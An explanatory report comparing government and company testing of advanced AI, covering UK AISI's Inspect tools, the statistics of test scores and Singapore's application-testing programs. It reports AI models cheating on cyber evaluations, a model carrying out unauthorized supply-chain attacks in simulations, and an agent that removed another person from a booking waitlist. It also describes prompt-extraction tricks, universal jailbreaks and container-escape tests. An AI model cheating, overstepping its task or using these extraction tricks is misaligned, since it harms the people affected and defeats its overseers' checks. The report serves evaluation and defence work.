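# Government-run AI security testing and how it differs from company-run evaluation

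## How AI models are tested before release, and who tests them

In government-run AI security testing, publicly funded organizations test advanced AI models, mostly for dangers such as help with cyber-attacks or with chemical and biological weapons. These models are the general-purpose systems behind products like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Britain set up the first such organization in November 2023, and about nine governments now have one or something close to it. The companies that build the models began testing them earlier and still do most of the testing before release.

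A state testing body is a publicly funded organization that tests AI models or publishes tools for testing them. Company-run evaluation is testing that a developer does on its own model or commissions and controls. A third-party evaluator is an outside private or non-profit organization that tests a developer's models. Pre-release testing, which the industry often calls pre-deployment testing, happens before customers or the public get the model.

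### What the tests look for

A capability test measures what a model can do, including things its maker doesn't want it to do, but not how it will behave in use. In early 2026 the UK's state testing body, the AI Security Institute (AISI), tested how well seven language models could carry out a long attack on two cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where testers can try out attacks safely. The models worked as agents, which means they used software tools to carry out a task of many steps, running a command, reading the output and choosing what to try next. Simpler capability tests often use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets testers compare models.

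A model's safeguards are the refusals, filters and monitoring meant to keep it from helping with harmful requests. Testers check whether these work by red-teaming, which means trying to make the system misbehave, as an attacker would. In February 2026 the UK institute published an automated technique for producing universal jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to answer a wide range of requests it should refuse. The technique worked against the best-defended systems.

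Testers also examine how a model behaves when nobody is trying to make it misbehave. In September 2026, the UK institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people rely on) in simulations, more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

Each of these results means little without the others. A very capable model with strong safeguards may be safer to release than a weaker one with none. Capabilities matter more than refusals for an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run, because a user can retrain it until it stops refusing.

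A score also depends on elicitation, which is the effort, tools and computing that a tester uses to bring out what a model can do. Testers normally cap the computing that an agent may use on a task. The UK institute found that raising the cap changed the measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks that agents could solve, and how fast the field appeared to be moving. A low score may therefore mean either that the model can't do the task or that the tester didn't get it to. High scores can also mislead, because models sometimes cheat. In July 2026 the institute reported that it had found models cheating in every one of its cyber capability evaluations.

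### How a company tests its own model

The large developers follow much the same sequence. Well before a model exists, the company commits to thresholds in a document called a safety framework. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework. A typical threshold is a level of capability, such as the ability to give real help to a person with basic scientific training who wants to make a biological weapon. If a model reaches the threshold, the company must have certain safeguards in place before release.

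Internal teams then test the model, often starting before training is finished. They run benchmarks, give agents long tasks and red-team the safeguards. The company may also invite third-party evaluators or a state testing body to test the model. Managers compare the results with the thresholds and decide whether to release the model, add safeguards first, offer it only to selected customers, or hold it back. If the model is released, the developer also publishes a system card, a report describing the model's tests and risks.

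A company has large advantages in testing its own model. It can look inside the model, test versions that don't have safeguards yet, and read training records that no outsider sees. It also has the computing power for thorough elicitation, and it can start months before anyone else, early enough for a bad result to change the model's training as well as its launch date.

But company-run testing has a conflict of interest. The company that will earn money from the release also wrote the thresholds, picked the tests, judged the results and chose the wording of the system card, and it can rewrite the framework. This need not involve dishonesty. The conflict matters most in elicitation, because a team under deadline pressure that stops trying to draw out the model's capabilities a little early will get a lower, more convenient danger score, and readers of the system card have little way to tell.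 Companies do have reasons to test properly, since a disaster would drive away customers and bring lawsuits, and many of their staff worry about the risks. However, those reasons have the least influence when a rival is about to launch.

According to Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026), the heads of several large AI developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House that provides for internal monitoring teams, independent outside assessments and independent board committees to receive the audit reports. An outside assessment is still company-run evaluation if the developer commissions and controls it.

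### How governments came to test models

Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister in 2023, argued that AI companies should not be left to evaluate their own models. His government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the same month it hosted an international AI summit at Bletchley Park, and the institute had begun pre-release testing by February 2024. The United States also announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards.

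Other governments soon set up their own testing bodies: Japan in February 2024, Singapore in May 2024, Canada and South Korea in November 2024, France in February 2025 and Australia in November 2025, according to *JAI-Trust*, a presentation by the director of Japan's institute (Murakami [村上], 2026). The European Union's AI Office, created in May 2024, does similar work and also applies the EU's AI law. Murakami sorts these bodies by approach. Britain and the United States built testing expertise inside government; the EU relies on law and market rules; Singapore, Canada and South Korea rely on open-source tools and researchers; and Japan wants government and industry to develop benchmarks together. In March 2026 Japan's institute had about 30 people, and the prime minister was asking for 200 to match Britain.

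In 2025 the two oldest institutes dropped "safety" from their names. The British one became the AI Security Institute in February. Kyle (2025), as technology secretary, wrote to a parliamentary committee that the new name better fitted the institute's focus on weapons, cyber-attacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The government added that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech", as quoted in GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*. Critics saw a turn towards the military. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) pointed to the institute's partnership with the defence ministry's science laboratory.

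In June 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* includes his complaint about "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* reports that an executive order of September 2026 told federal agencies to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The US center is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

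In Britain, the institute's tests seem to have changed less than its name. It was already testing for cyber, chemical and biological dangers in May 2024, before the renaming, and well afterward it published work on whether chatbots misinform voters and why models flatter their users. The American change was more substantial because it gave the center a diplomatic task that measurement laboratories don't ordinarily have.

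The international network was also renamed. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. It aims to agree on methods so that a result from one country means the same in another. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the network's first guide, which was completed that July and is meant for third-party evaluators. The guide covers benchmark choice, comparability between evaluations,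 elicitation and log-keeping.

Most of these bodies lack a regulator's powers to demand documents, impose fines or keep a product off the market. The UK institute cannot even compel a company to hand over a model, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) note in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. The EU and China, however, do back their testing with law. State testing bodies also differ from product-safety laboratories, which check a kettle or a car seat against a written standard and pass or fail it. Nobody has yet agreed on a pass mark for advanced AI, so a state testing body usually reports how much a model can do and leaves others to decide how much is too much. Cavanaugh and Camilleri would move Britain a step closer to the laboratory approach. Under their proposal, the institute would help set requirements, and the national accreditation service would certify private testing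 firms that met them, but not the AI models themselves.

Third-party evaluators, such as the British firm Apollo Research, use much the same methods as the state bodies but generally lack the state's secret knowledge. Few private firms have access to a nuclear-weapons scientist who can check a model's answers. The US center leads a task force on national-security testing, which more than ten agencies had joined by May 2026, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. The founding members included the National Security Agency and the Energy Department with ten of its national laboratories.

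### Five questions to ask of any tester

The label on a tester says little about what its results are worth. The answers to five questions say more.

1. Who pays for the tester, and who directs it? Taxpayers fund the UK institute, and the government promised it another £120 million in October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. A third-party evaluator may live on donations, or on fees from the companies whose models it tests.
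2. What access does it have? At one end is the finished product that any customer can use; at the other are the model's parameters and versions without safeguards. Time counts as access too. Three days with a model before launch allow much less elicitation than three months.
3. Who chooses the tests? A model that has met the questions in training will score well on them without having the skill. Testers therefore keep withheld test data, questions that they hold secret from developers, and this only works if the developer doesn't choose the test.
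4. Who may publish the results? Full openness has its own danger, since a detailed report on a model's weapons knowledge could help someone build the weapon. Canada's institute, in a piece that the AI Security Institute summarizes, recommends being open about purpose and method while holding back hazardous test questions and the details of successful jailbreaks. A developer's wish to avoid embarrassment is a different matter, but from outside the two can look alike.
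5. What follows from a bad result? France's institute advises evaluators to settle in advance which decision a test will inform and which results would change it. Where testing is voluntary, that decision normally rests with the developer.

### Independent of whom?

Governments and companies alike praise "independent" testing, and the word covers at least three things.

A tester's independence usually means independence from the company whose model it tests. State testing bodies do well on financial independence, but independence is harder when it comes to access, because a tester that needs a company's goodwill to see its next model has a reason to be tactful about the current one. Governments also want things from AI companies besides safety. The UK government press release *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, which gave the institute its new name,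 also announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI to help the economy grow.

A government testing body can be independent of AI companies and still answer to the government of the day. The UK institute was part of a ministry until July 2026, when a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished that ministry and the institute moved to the Cabinet Office. The Cabinet Office also leads the adoption of AI across the civil service, according to its *Machinery of Government changes*, so the same department promotes AI and looks for its dangers. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, warned that random reorganizations make civil servants leave, as Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* reports. Being close to the government can also lead to more openness. In November 2026 Burnham asked the institute to publish a letter in which it had briefed the prime minister on growing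 risks, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

Independence from national interests is the rarest kind of independence among testers. NIST says the US center's tasks include guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and helping to secure US dominance of international standards. The center's measurements may still be accurate, but these tasks are a reason to look for a second opinion when it compares an American model with a Chinese one.

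National interest can also determine who gets to test a model. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK institute until American agencies had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that Anthropic did not give the institute Claude Mythos 5.1, saying that only a set of US organizations could have it. The institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, so it was not completely excluded. The administration had reversed the request by 11 October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the interruption lasted 17 days.

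## Inspect, the British government's open-source testing software

Testing an AI model requires a program that sends it questions, carries out the actions it requests, collects its answers and marks them. Organizations often wrote their own programs, which made their results hard for others to repeat. The UK institute also wrote its own, called Inspect, and on 10 May 2024 released it for anyone to use. According to the UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* (2024), Inspect was the first AI safety testing platform to be led and released by a state-backed body.

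The institute has no legal powers, so it can get others to use its testing methods only by making them easy to adopt. The government hoped that free software would bring "a consistent approach to AI safety evaluations around the world". Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, argued in UK AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024) that AI needs coordination across borders and institutions, and that open-source software is one way to achieve it.

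The institute chose the permissive MIT license for Inspect, which lets anyone run the code, change it and sell products built on it if they keep the copyright notice. J.J. Allaire, the engineer who led the work, was known for popular open-source programs such as RStudio. Allaire (2024) wrote in *Case Study* that the license would help build trust because outsiders could check the institute's methods. He also expected it to influence the standards and practices of others in the market.

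### One small test, from question to log

UK AISI's *Sandboxing*, part of the software's documentation, includes a small test in which a model has to find out whether a folder contains a file called bar.txt.

Every Inspect test starts from a dataset, a table in which each row has an input (the question for the model) and a target (the right answer, or guidance for grading). Here the table has one row, with the question about bar.txt as the input and "Yes" as the target. The row also includes the file, which contains the word "hello", and Inspect puts the file in place before the test begins.

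The next part of the test, the solver, gets an answer from the model. The simplest solver sends the question and collects the reply, but a language model only produces text and can't look inside a folder. The solver for this test therefore first gives the model a tool, a small piece of code called list_files, with a description of what it does. The model writes a request to use the tool on the current folder. Inspect carries out the request and sends back the list of files, and the model then writes its answer.

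The listing runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the model's actions can affect. By default, the sandbox is a container, created with the program Docker, that has its own files and no network connection. Inspect runs outside the container and sends commands in. Listing files barely needs a sandbox, but an agent that writes and runs its own programs could damage the tester's computer or reach the internet without one. If a tester supplies a custom Docker configuration, it replaces Inspect's settings. Docker allows outgoing connections by default, so the tester then has to turn the network off again.

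The scorer then compares the answer with the target, in this case by checking whether the word "Yes" appears in the model's reply. This check is quick and takes little compute, but a model that guesses "Yes" without looking also passes. Adding a second row about a file that doesn't exist would detect such guessing.

Inspect logs the messages, tool requests, score and settings, and the tester can open the log in a browser. The tester can tell a lucky guess from a real success because the log shows that the model never used the tool. Logs also reveal marking mistakes. UK AISI's *Log Viewer* gives the example of a scorer that treats "1,242" and "1242.00" as different answers. A single command packs the logs and the viewer into a folder that the tester can put on a website, where outsiders can read every answer behind the score.

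Larger tests have the same parts. In a capture-the-flag exercise, where an agent has to break into a computer and find a hidden piece of text, the solver is a loop in which the model reasons, uses a tool, sees the result and repeats. The example in UK AISI's *Inspect* allows 30 messages and three attempts at the answer. Free-text answers are harder to mark. One practice dataset includes the question of how to store passwords securely, with the target "strong hashing algorithms with salt like Argon2 or bcrypt". A correct answer could be worded in many ways, so the scorer uses a language model to judge it. The model under test grades its own answers unless the tester names another model.

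### What a score of 70% is worth

Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly. The tester could have asked a different 100 questions and would then have got a slightly different score. The standard error measures how much such scores vary. For right-or-wrong answers it is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions:

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 100) ≈ 0.046, or 4.6 percentage points.

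A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 9 points, on either side of the score, so it runs from 61% to 79%. If many testers each drew their own 100 questions and calculated an interval this way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the model's true rate. To halve the standard error, a tester needs four times as many questions.

Tests of dangerous capabilities often have far fewer trials, since a single long cyber-attack by an agent can be expensive to run. If an agent succeeds in three of ten attempts, the formula above gives an interval from 2% to 58%. But the formula calculates the error from the observed rate, and ten attempts are a poor guide to the true rate. It breaks down when the observed rate is 0% or 100%. An agent that fails all ten attempts gets a standard error of zero, as if the tester had shown that it could never succeed.

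For pass-or-fail scores, UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics* recommends the Wilson interval instead. This interval contains every possible true success rate that is within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, with the standard error calculated from the possible rate rather than the observed one. Three successes in ten attempts give an interval of 11% to 60%. Ten failures in ten give an interval of 0% to 28%, so a model reported to have "failed every attempt" may still have a true success rate of one in four.

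Both calculations assume that the questions are independent, and often they aren't. If 100 questions come in 20 groups of five, each group about the same passage, a model that misreads a passage may get all five wrong. In the worst case, where the answers in each group are always all right or all wrong, the tester has only 20 independent observations. The standard error then rises from 4.6 points to about 10, and the interval widens to between 50% and 90%. Inspect can correct for this if the tester specifies which questions belong together.

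Comparing two models is easier when both have answered the same questions. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes two ways to do it. Suppose model A gets 70 of 100 questions right and model B gets 60. If the tester treats the two scores as unrelated, the confidence interval for the 10-point difference runs from −3 to 23, so B might be the better model. The tester can instead subtract the scores question by question. If the models disagree on only 14 questions, of which A gets 12 right and B gets two, the interval shrinks to between 3 and 17 points, and A's lead is unlikely to be luck. Many public rankings give only average scores, so readers can't make the second comparison.

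Models also give different answers to the same question on different tries, so testers repeat each question. Abbas and colleagues recommend adding repeats until the variation within each question, divided by the number of repeats, is small compared with the variation between questions. After that, extra repeats add almost no precision, and the money is better spent on more questions.

These intervals account only for random variation. If a faulty tool stops the agent on half the tasks, the tester will get a narrow interval around the wrong number.

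### What the institute added

Most of the later additions deal with problems that Inspect's users ran into once they had the basic program.

The first was a shortage of ready-made tests. Researchers usually publish a new benchmark as a paper with rough code, and every organization that wanted to use the benchmark had to get that code working. In November 2024 the institute, the London nonprofit Arcadia Impact and Canada's Vector Institute launched Inspect Evals, a shared collection of benchmarks rewritten for Inspect. Benchmarks for agents had been slow and complicated to set up, but Allaire wrote in *Announcing Inspect Evals* that a single command could now run one against any model. The collection grew from dozens of benchmarks to more than 200 by June 2026.

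Volunteers did much of the rewriting, working for five weeks in groups of five to ten engineers under a project manager. They ran each new version on part of the benchmark to check that its score came within 5% of the original. Abbas and colleagues found that it often didn't, because the original researchers hadn't published their exact settings. To save money, volunteers often tested only 10–20% of the questions or stopped after spending $100, so they could miss rare faults. When the maintainers compared models, they gave each one the plain question without tailoring the prompt to the model, which is consistent but does little to draw out a model's full ability.

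In August 2025 the institute released a sandboxing toolkit. Existing sandboxes were too limited for agents. Some could run a program safely but wouldn't let it use files or the internet, which a realistic task may require. The toolkit offers Docker containers, a system called Kubernetes for larger and more complex environments, and full virtual machines for high-risk tests. UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes accompanying guidance, under which testers decide separately which tools the model may use, how strongly to isolate it from the host computer, and what it may reach over the network. At the time the institute was mainly worried about agents damaging systems by accident, though it was already running tests in which agents deliberately tried to escape.

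Another problem was reading the logs. A transcript, the full record of one attempt, can run to dozens of pages, and a round of testing produces thousands of them. UK AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* points out that a pass rate alone doesn't show why an agent failed. For the case study *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, the institute's researchers went through 6,390 transcripts and found faulty use of tools among the failures, as well as refusals, which don't show that an agent can't do a hacking task.

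Inspect Scout, which the institute built with the nonprofit Meridian Labs and described in February 2026, automates this reading. The tester writes or chooses a scanner, a function that searches transcripts for one thing, such as refusals, attempts to use a missing tool, or signs that the model knew it was in a test. Scanners can be language models and can make mistakes, so UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* tells testers to read some transcripts themselves first and check a sample of the scanner's findings against human judgment. The US center had already built a similar tool on Inspect to catch cheating. Three models read each transcript and rate from 1 to 10 how confident they are that the agent cheated, and the center counts cases with an average rating of 5 or more, according to CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025).

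Transect, released in October 2026, is a tool for understanding what an agent did. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* describes using it to follow an agent's work, choose what to look at closely and check an interpretation against the transcript.

Testing can also be expensive, because some tests now use hundreds of millions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and developers release models quickly. Testers normally fix the number of repeats in advance, so they keep paying to repeat tasks whose result is already clear. The free package optstop, from summer 2026, stops early when the estimate of the success rate is precise enough or when its range of uncertainty has stopped changing. Stopping early can miss a rare success, and one success in several hundred attempts may be what a safety tester is looking for, so optstop requires more data when the estimated success rate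 is below 1%.

Pilditch's *Knowing When to Stop* explains the statistics behind optstop. UK AISI's *Optimal stopping* reports that in trials, optstop saved between 57% and 97% of the planned runs without affecting the scores. Those trials used public benchmarks of mathematics, science questions and writing, where many repeats can be run cheaply. A tester who can afford only ten attempts at a cyber range has fewer to cut, though each attempt saved is worth more.

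The Engineering Playbook of June 2026 describes the infrastructure that supports testing. A testing body needs somewhere safe to run untrusted code, workstations and data storage for researchers, enough computing power to host the largest open-weight models itself, and a way to control and audit its use of companies' models. New teams kept working this out from scratch. The playbook explains how the institute does these things and links to the institute's code where it has been published.

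### Who uses Inspect, and what stays private

The US center, CAISI, runs its evaluations on Inspect, according to its website. It also helped shape the features of the British software Scout and contributed to a joint paper on reading transcripts, according to CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*. METR, an American nonprofit that tests models, calls Inspect "absolutely central" to its evaluations in a statement printed in UK AISI's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*. Apollo Research dropped its own testing software after a three-month trial and now builds all its new tests on Inspect.

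It is less clear how much companies use Inspect. In November 2024 Allaire counted more than 50 contributors to its code, including people at other state institutes and at frontier labs, the companies that build the most advanced models. By June 2026 there were more than 240. The extensions that UK AISI lists include Petri, a program from Anthropic that makes up scenarios to test how a model behaves, and tools from the AI companies Hugging Face and Groq. Engineers at these companies therefore know the software and build on it, but this isn't evidence that a large developer relies on Inspect when it decides whether to release a model. The institute's June 2026 account of Inspect's users names Apollo and METR and mentions other governments, but no large developer.

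Inspect is no longer purely a government product either. Allaire founded Meridian Labs, which now develops it jointly with the institute.

Anyone can download Inspect, but the institute doesn't publish all the tests it runs with it. In March 2026 it released a benchmark that measures whether agents can break out of their containers. Help Net Security's *Breaking out* reports that the public part covers known types of weakness, while the institute keeps a private test set for its own use to protect security and the integrity of the results. The Playbook also opens only parts of the institute's research systems. This division is sensible, but outsiders can repeat only the tests on public benchmarks and have to take many of the institute's most important results on trust.

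### Does giving away software bring influence?

Allaire expected that a state body with no legal powers could shape how others test by giving them good tools, and this has partly happened.

Inspect has made results easier to compare and repeat. For example, the US center based its version of Cybench, a public benchmark of hacking exercises, on the one in Inspect Evals, according to an institute researcher quoted in Arcadia Impact's *Inspect Evals*. If the British institute and the US center run the same code and get different scores, they can rule out differences in code, a common cause, and check the settings or the version of the model.

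Small organizations also gain a lot from Inspect. Apollo said that it had "features which would take us months to build ourselves". Without free software, a university group or a new institute in a country with little AI industry might do no serious testing at all. When more organizations can test, governments also have more places to get a second opinion.

Inspect's least visible influence may be on how people report test results. In its *Best Practices for Evaluations*, UK AISI asks contributors to report at least the accuracy and its standard error for any pass-or-fail test. No law requires AI companies to report a standard error, but Inspect's scorers typically calculate one automatically, so users have to make an effort to leave it out.

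Sharing software does not make a tester independent. A company that runs Inspect on its own model still controls the test, and the license doesn't require it to publish the results. Scores can also differ widely even when testers run the same benchmark in Inspect. For example, if an agent has a 30% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, a company that allows one attempt will report a success rate of 30%. A company that allows three attempts and counts any success will report 66%, because the chance of failing all three is 0.7³, or about 34%. Both companies would be reporting honestly, but a reader who sees that both used Inspect might wrongly assume that the figures are comparable. The reader would need the log, or at least the settings, to notice the difference.

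The other objection is that many users now depend on a few maintainers. Abbas and colleagues, who ran Inspect Evals, warned that a central collection can become a single point of failure, spread one mistake to all its users, and lead the whole field to measure the same things and miss others. An update to an outside library that the benchmarks relied on broke some of them completely. Other changes can alter a score without anyone noticing.

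Their funding was also uncertain. In autumn 2025 Arcadia Impact, which maintained Inspect Evals under contract to the institute, asked for funding for the equivalent of three full-time staff. It got enough for 1.2, less than the 1.5 it had before. It expected to have about two-thirds of the engineering hours it needed to respond to most problems within three days. Testers at both the UK institute and the US center relied on the collection, some of them for pre-release testing, and staff at both were already complaining about errors in the benchmarks. To get through the autumn, Arcadia Impact asked private donors for $50,000 and got it, partly from Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo, who thought a large funder should be paying.

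If the institute lost interest, the license would limit the damage by letting anyone copy the code and continue developing it, though someone would still have to pay the engineers.

On balance, the claim holds for methods. Other testers, including a foreign government's, have adopted the institute's software and some of its practices because these save them work. The claim doesn't hold for decisions that companies would rather make alone, such as which dangers to test for, when to give outsiders access and what to do about a bad result, because free software gives companies no reason to change their minds about those.

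### Tools that companies own

Companies also give away testing software, so Inspect's usefulness doesn't come from the British government's ownership. Microsoft's PyRIT, an open-source program for red-teaming, automates attacks on an AI system and scores whether each one achieved its objective, such as getting instructions for making a firebomb. Inspect has a broader purpose, since it also measures what models can do when nobody is attacking them.

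PyRIT sets a high standard for checking automatic graders. Microsoft's *Scorer Metrics* explains how it compares their results with human labels. If 20 of 1,000 replies are harmful, a grader that never finds any harm is 98% accurate but useless. Microsoft therefore measures precision, the share of flagged replies that were harmful, and recall, the share of harmful replies that the grader caught, as well as accuracy. Inspect can measure how far several graders agree with one another, but this doesn't show whether they are right.

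OpenAI now owns Promptfoo, an open-source tool that software developers use to compare models and test their applications for weaknesses. Because the code is open, a bias toward OpenAI's models would be hard to hide. Ownership matters more for the tool's future, since the owner decides which attacks to add, which rivals' models to support well and whether later versions stay free. A government can neglect its software or cut the budget, as Arcadia found, but it doesn't sell a model that could perform badly in the software's tests.

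Anthropic seems to have taken this concern seriously. In May 2026 it handed the development of Petri to Meridian Labs to keep the tool independent of any single developer, so that the industry and public bodies would see its findings as neutral, according to IT Brief UK. Meridian, a nonprofit, now maintains Petri and helps develop Inspect, which began in government. This makes Petri more neutral, but it also makes testers everywhere even more dependent on the same few engineers.

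## State testing tools for companies that use AI: Singapore, Japan and two American testbeds

Most companies that use AI don't build their own models. A hospital or bank rents a model from a developer, adds its own instructions, documents and filters, and gives the finished product, called an application, to staff or customers. The application can fail even when the model is good. For example, a hospital's chatbot may give the wrong dose if it looks up an outdated dosing guideline, even if the model reads the guideline correctly.

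Inspect's best-known users are specialists who study the models themselves. Singapore and Japan have built simpler tools for companies that use AI, and in 2026 two American agencies opened testbeds, facilities where others can have their models tested. In most cases, these governments supply the software, the test data or an introduction to a tester, and someone else runs the tests.

### Singapore's do-it-yourself tests

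Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) regulates telecoms and media and promotes the technology industry. In 2024 its nonprofit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, released Project Moonshot, free software that combines benchmarks with red-teaming and takes little skill to use. The foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing* gives an example in which the user connects Moonshot to an application, picks a risk, such as the disclosure of private data, and chooses how many prompts to send. A second language model judges the replies, and Moonshot turns the score into a grade from A to E.

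Applications need testing after launch as well as before, because companies keep changing them and developers keep replacing the underlying models. A later version of Moonshot fits into a software pipeline, the automated steps that a change to a program goes through before it reaches users. A single command runs the chosen tests, and a company can set them to run whenever there is a new model or update, according to IMDA. The first tests in this version suited only applications that answer questions.

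Moonshot's users still have to decide what to test. In May 2025 IMDA announced a draft Starter Kit, a voluntary guide to testing applications built on language models. PR Newswire's *Singapore Unveils Insights from World's First Technical Testing of Real World Applications* (2025) lists the draft's four risks: made-up answers, undesirable content, data disclosure, and vulnerability to prompts that try to override the safety rules. The final version, IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), adds a fifth, biased decisions. To look for bias, a tester can change one detail of the input, such as a job candidate's sex, and see whether the decision changes.

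Under the kit, a company first picks the risks that matter for its product and sets a pass mark for each. It then tests the whole application from the outside, as a user would, before testing the parts. Testing the parts can uncover faults that don't show in the answers. For example, a chatbot may answer one question correctly even though its search step fetched irrelevant documents, but the same fault could lead to a wrong answer to the next question.

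IMDA doesn't set the pass marks. It argues, correctly, that no single standard could suit both a medical diagnosis tool and a customer helpline, but its approach leaves each company to decide how good its own product has to be.

The kit recommends at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. Even if an application passes all 50 prompts, the Wilson interval for its true failure rate reaches about 7%. Rare failures need far more prompts, and the kit underestimates how many. It gives roughly 10,000 as the number needed to detect a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence. An application with that failure rate has a 0.9999ⁿ chance of passing *n* independent prompts. For 10,000 prompts this is 37%, so the tester has only a 63% chance of seeing even one failure. Reaching 99.99% takes about 92,000 prompts. The error strengthens the case for IMDA's advice to add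 red-teaming, in which testers look for weak points, when rare failures matter.

### Pairing companies with testers

In February 2025 IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation began a pilot that paired 17 companies with 16 specialist testing firms. The foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* reports that even deciding what to test was hard. Participants rarely used ready-made benchmarks, except to check for harmful content in applications that outsiders could use. Most often they tested with data made for the particular application, and many added red-teaming or simulated users.

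In July 2025 the pilot became a continuing program, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026) reports that the sandbox had supported tests of 30 applications from 14 sectors by May 2026. One firm tested a chatbot that junior doctors at Changi General Hospital can ask about diagnosis, treatment and doses. Another tested a chatbot that gives children and teenagers early emotional support.

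IMDA and AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025) limits the tests to the application and excludes the underlying model. The testing firm always runs the tests, and the results stay between the firm and its client unless one of them asks for a regulator to see them. Regulators may observe the tests, but a company can refuse. Participants must publish some details, including the risks they considered, their methods and the difficulties they met, but they don't have to publish the scores. IMDA was working on a way to pay part of the testers' fees.

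These rules make it easy to join, since a bad result won't embarrass anyone. Other companies can also learn from the published methods, but a patient or parent can't find out from the sandbox whether either chatbot did well.

The sandbox also depends on the quality of the testing firms, which buyers have had no easy way to judge. In May 2026 Singapore announced an accreditation scheme for testers, to start by the third quarter of the year. Assessors would check a firm's technical skill against guidelines such as the Starter Kit, as well as its finances and good standing, according to The Straits Times' *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026). Alex Leung, co-founder of the testing firm Vulcan, told the newspaper that many testers may only run public datasets or stock jailbreaks against a client's system. Accreditation could weed out such firms, but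 it wouldn't certify the applications they test.

Singapore also has its own AI Safety Institute for testing the models themselves, and it is seeking better access to them. The Straits Times' *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI* reports that IMDA and Microsoft agreed in June 2026 to develop ways of testing models together, including tests of how safely they work in different languages.

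### Secrets, languages and agents

IMDA also held a red-teaming challenge in 2026, where more than 80 participants from 14 Asian countries attacked simulated AI applications to try to extract protected data. The organizers set seven challenges at three levels of difficulty, in English and regional languages. As in other capture-the-flag exercises, participants scored points for extracting the hidden text, or flag, by permitted means.

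Simple tricks often worked on the weakly protected applications, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026). Participants asked an application to repeat its setup instructions word for word, claimed to be its owner, or proposed a game in which each side would reveal its flag. An application might also refuse a prompt the first time but reveal the secret when the prompt was repeated. A single refusal is therefore weak evidence of security. If an application leaks on 5% of independent tries, an attacker who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of success.

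One participant needed 1.09 hours and 58 techniques to get the data out of an application in English. The same application revealed it at once in Khmer, the main language of Cambodia, when asked whether it knew any special words. IMDA suggests that the model had learned from less Khmer text and didn't connect "special words" with the information it was supposed to protect. This is only one comparison, and if the participant did the English version first, an hour of practice may have helped. Still, it shows that a company can't assume that safeguards that work in English will work in every other language its chatbot offers.

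An international network of state testing bodies held joint testing exercises in November 2024 and February 2025, and a third, on agents, later in 2025. Eight countries and the European Commission took part in the third. Singapore's institute led the tests for fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK institute led those for cyber-attacks. The testers gave open-weight and closed models tasks from public benchmarks. They cared more about learning how to test agents in different languages than about how the models scored.

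Agents are harder to test than chatbots because they can do damage while reaching a correct result. The Straits Times' *Singapore launches new tool kit to help firms test AI agents* describes an agent in Australia that was assigned to book a gym class. The agent found a weakness in the booking system and removed somebody else from the waiting list. A tester who checked only whether the user got into the class could have marked this as a success.

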